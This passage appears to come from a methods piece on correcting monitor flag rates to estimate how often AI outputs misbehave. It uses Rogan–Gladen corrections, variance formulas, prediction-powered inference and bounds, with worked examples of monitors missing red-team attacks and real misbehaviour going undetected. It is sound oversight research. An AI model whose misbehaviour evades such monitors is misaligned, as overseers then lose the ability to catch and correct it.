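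The automated check flagged none of the 100 rounds in a second batch, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives no estimate here, because a check that never flags anything has a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. The number of flags would be zero whether 1% or 50% of the rounds were defective, so no correction can recover the defect rate from the flags. Where the check did flag something, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the raw count understates the number of defects by a factor of three to six.

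In a larger set of 220 rounds, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125. By a keyword count, 114 of these notes described trouble with the customer's cart or with confirming the order, such as a confirmation that failed to place it. But the judge could score the agent on only three things: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising its replies. It filed 113 of the 114 notes under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check that could block a release did not use the judge's scores. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules.

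In an earlier set of 381 rounds, that check failed 121, all because the agent had returned no response. Entering those failures into the Rogan–Gladen formula as quality defects would have produced a plausible number that didn't measure quality.

The authors work for the company that built the agent. Recurrent defects in coffee orders are not attacks by a capable model, so the rates won't carry over to a control evaluation. The distinction between noticing and flagging still applies, because evaluators who tested this judge by reading its notes would have measured a far lower miss rate than the system's actual rate. Evaluators should count an attack as caught only if it produces the flag that reviewers would receive.

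### Uncertain error rates, and rates with only a bound

The basic correction treats both error rates as known. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in all the inputs. The paper estimates what share of a model's answers are correct, but the mathematics is the same. In its example, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so its raw score is too high if fewer than 75% of the answers are correct and too low if more are. In the running example, the share of outputs the monitor flags overstates the rate of misbehaviour if the true rate is below about 17% and understates it if the true rate is higher.

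The uncertainty comes from three samples. Apart from a small adjustment for limited sample sizes, the variance of the estimate is

[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − π)² × f(1 − f)/h + π² × m(1 − m)/a] / (1 − m − f)²

where n is the number of outputs in use, h the number of honest outputs that the evaluators used to measure f, and a the number of attacks they used to measure m. The company has 10,000 outputs with 200 flagged, 1,000 honest outputs with ten flagged and 200 attacks with ten missed. With the adjustment, the 95% interval for the share of misbehaving outputs runs from 0.2% to 1.7%, around the basic estimate of 1.06%.

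About 84% of this variance comes from the honest sample, and only 0.2% from the attacks. To narrow the interval, the company should label more honest outputs. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a pilot of perhaps ten cases of each type, then labelling more of whichever type contributes more uncertainty. A pilot that small suits judges that err 10% or 30% of the time. But with a false-alarm rate of 1%, ten honest outputs will produce no false alarm nine times in ten, so the company would need a much larger pilot.

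Prediction-powered inference, a newer family of methods, corrects the flagged share directly. Analysts measure the average difference between the true labels and the monitor's flags on a set of labelled cases, then add it to the flagged share in use. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can give less variable estimates but show that they can be biased if the labelled cases differ from those in use. In the running example, the monitor missed ten attacks and raised ten false alarms among the 1,200 labelled cases, so the average difference is zero and the method would leave the estimate at 2%, almost double the 1.06% from Rogan–Gladen. The errors cancel only because the evaluators made one labelled case in six an attack, which is far higher than the share in use.

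Prediction-powered inference avoids this bias if the labelled cases are a random sample of real traffic. But if 0.1% of outputs were misbehaving, a random sample of 1,000 would contain one on average, and the correction would depend heavily on whether the sample happened to include none, one or two.

The Rogan–Gladen method does not depend on how many attacks the evaluators put in the labelled set, because it measures the miss rate only on attacks and the false-alarm rate only on honest outputs. But it requires both rates to be the same in use as in the test. If the monitor catches 95% of the red team's attacks but only half of the model's real misbehaviour, the true share is 2.04%, outside the interval of 0.2% to 1.7%.

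A developer that doesn't trust its measured rates this much can use bounds instead of single values. Suppose it claims only that the false-alarm rate is between 0.5% and 1.7% and the miss rate between 2.4% and 9.0%. Putting the most extreme combinations into the formula gives a share of misbehaving outputs between 0.3% and 1.7%. These bounds allow for any relationship between the two errors and don't require the developer to say which values are more likely. But if the ranges for the two error rates are separate 95% intervals, the developer can be only 90% confident that both hold. The bounds also leave out chance variation in the number of flags. The developer could widen them to allow for real misbehaviour that is harder to catch than the red team's, but it can't calculate by how much.

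Bounds are most useful for showing what the developer doesn't know. Suppose the developer knows that the monitor's false-alarm rate is 1% but has no upper bound on its miss rate. If the monitor flags 2% of outputs, at least 1.01% of outputs must contain misbehaviour, which is the figure if it misses nothing. The figure rises to 11% if the monitor misses 90% of misbehaviour and to 100% if it misses 98%, so the flags don't set a maximum.

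The miss rate affects the estimated number of undetected misbehaving outputs through both the estimated total and the share that goes undetected. With 200 flags among 10,000 outputs a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be about five undetected cases at a miss rate of 5%, about 18 at 15%, and about 102 at 50%.
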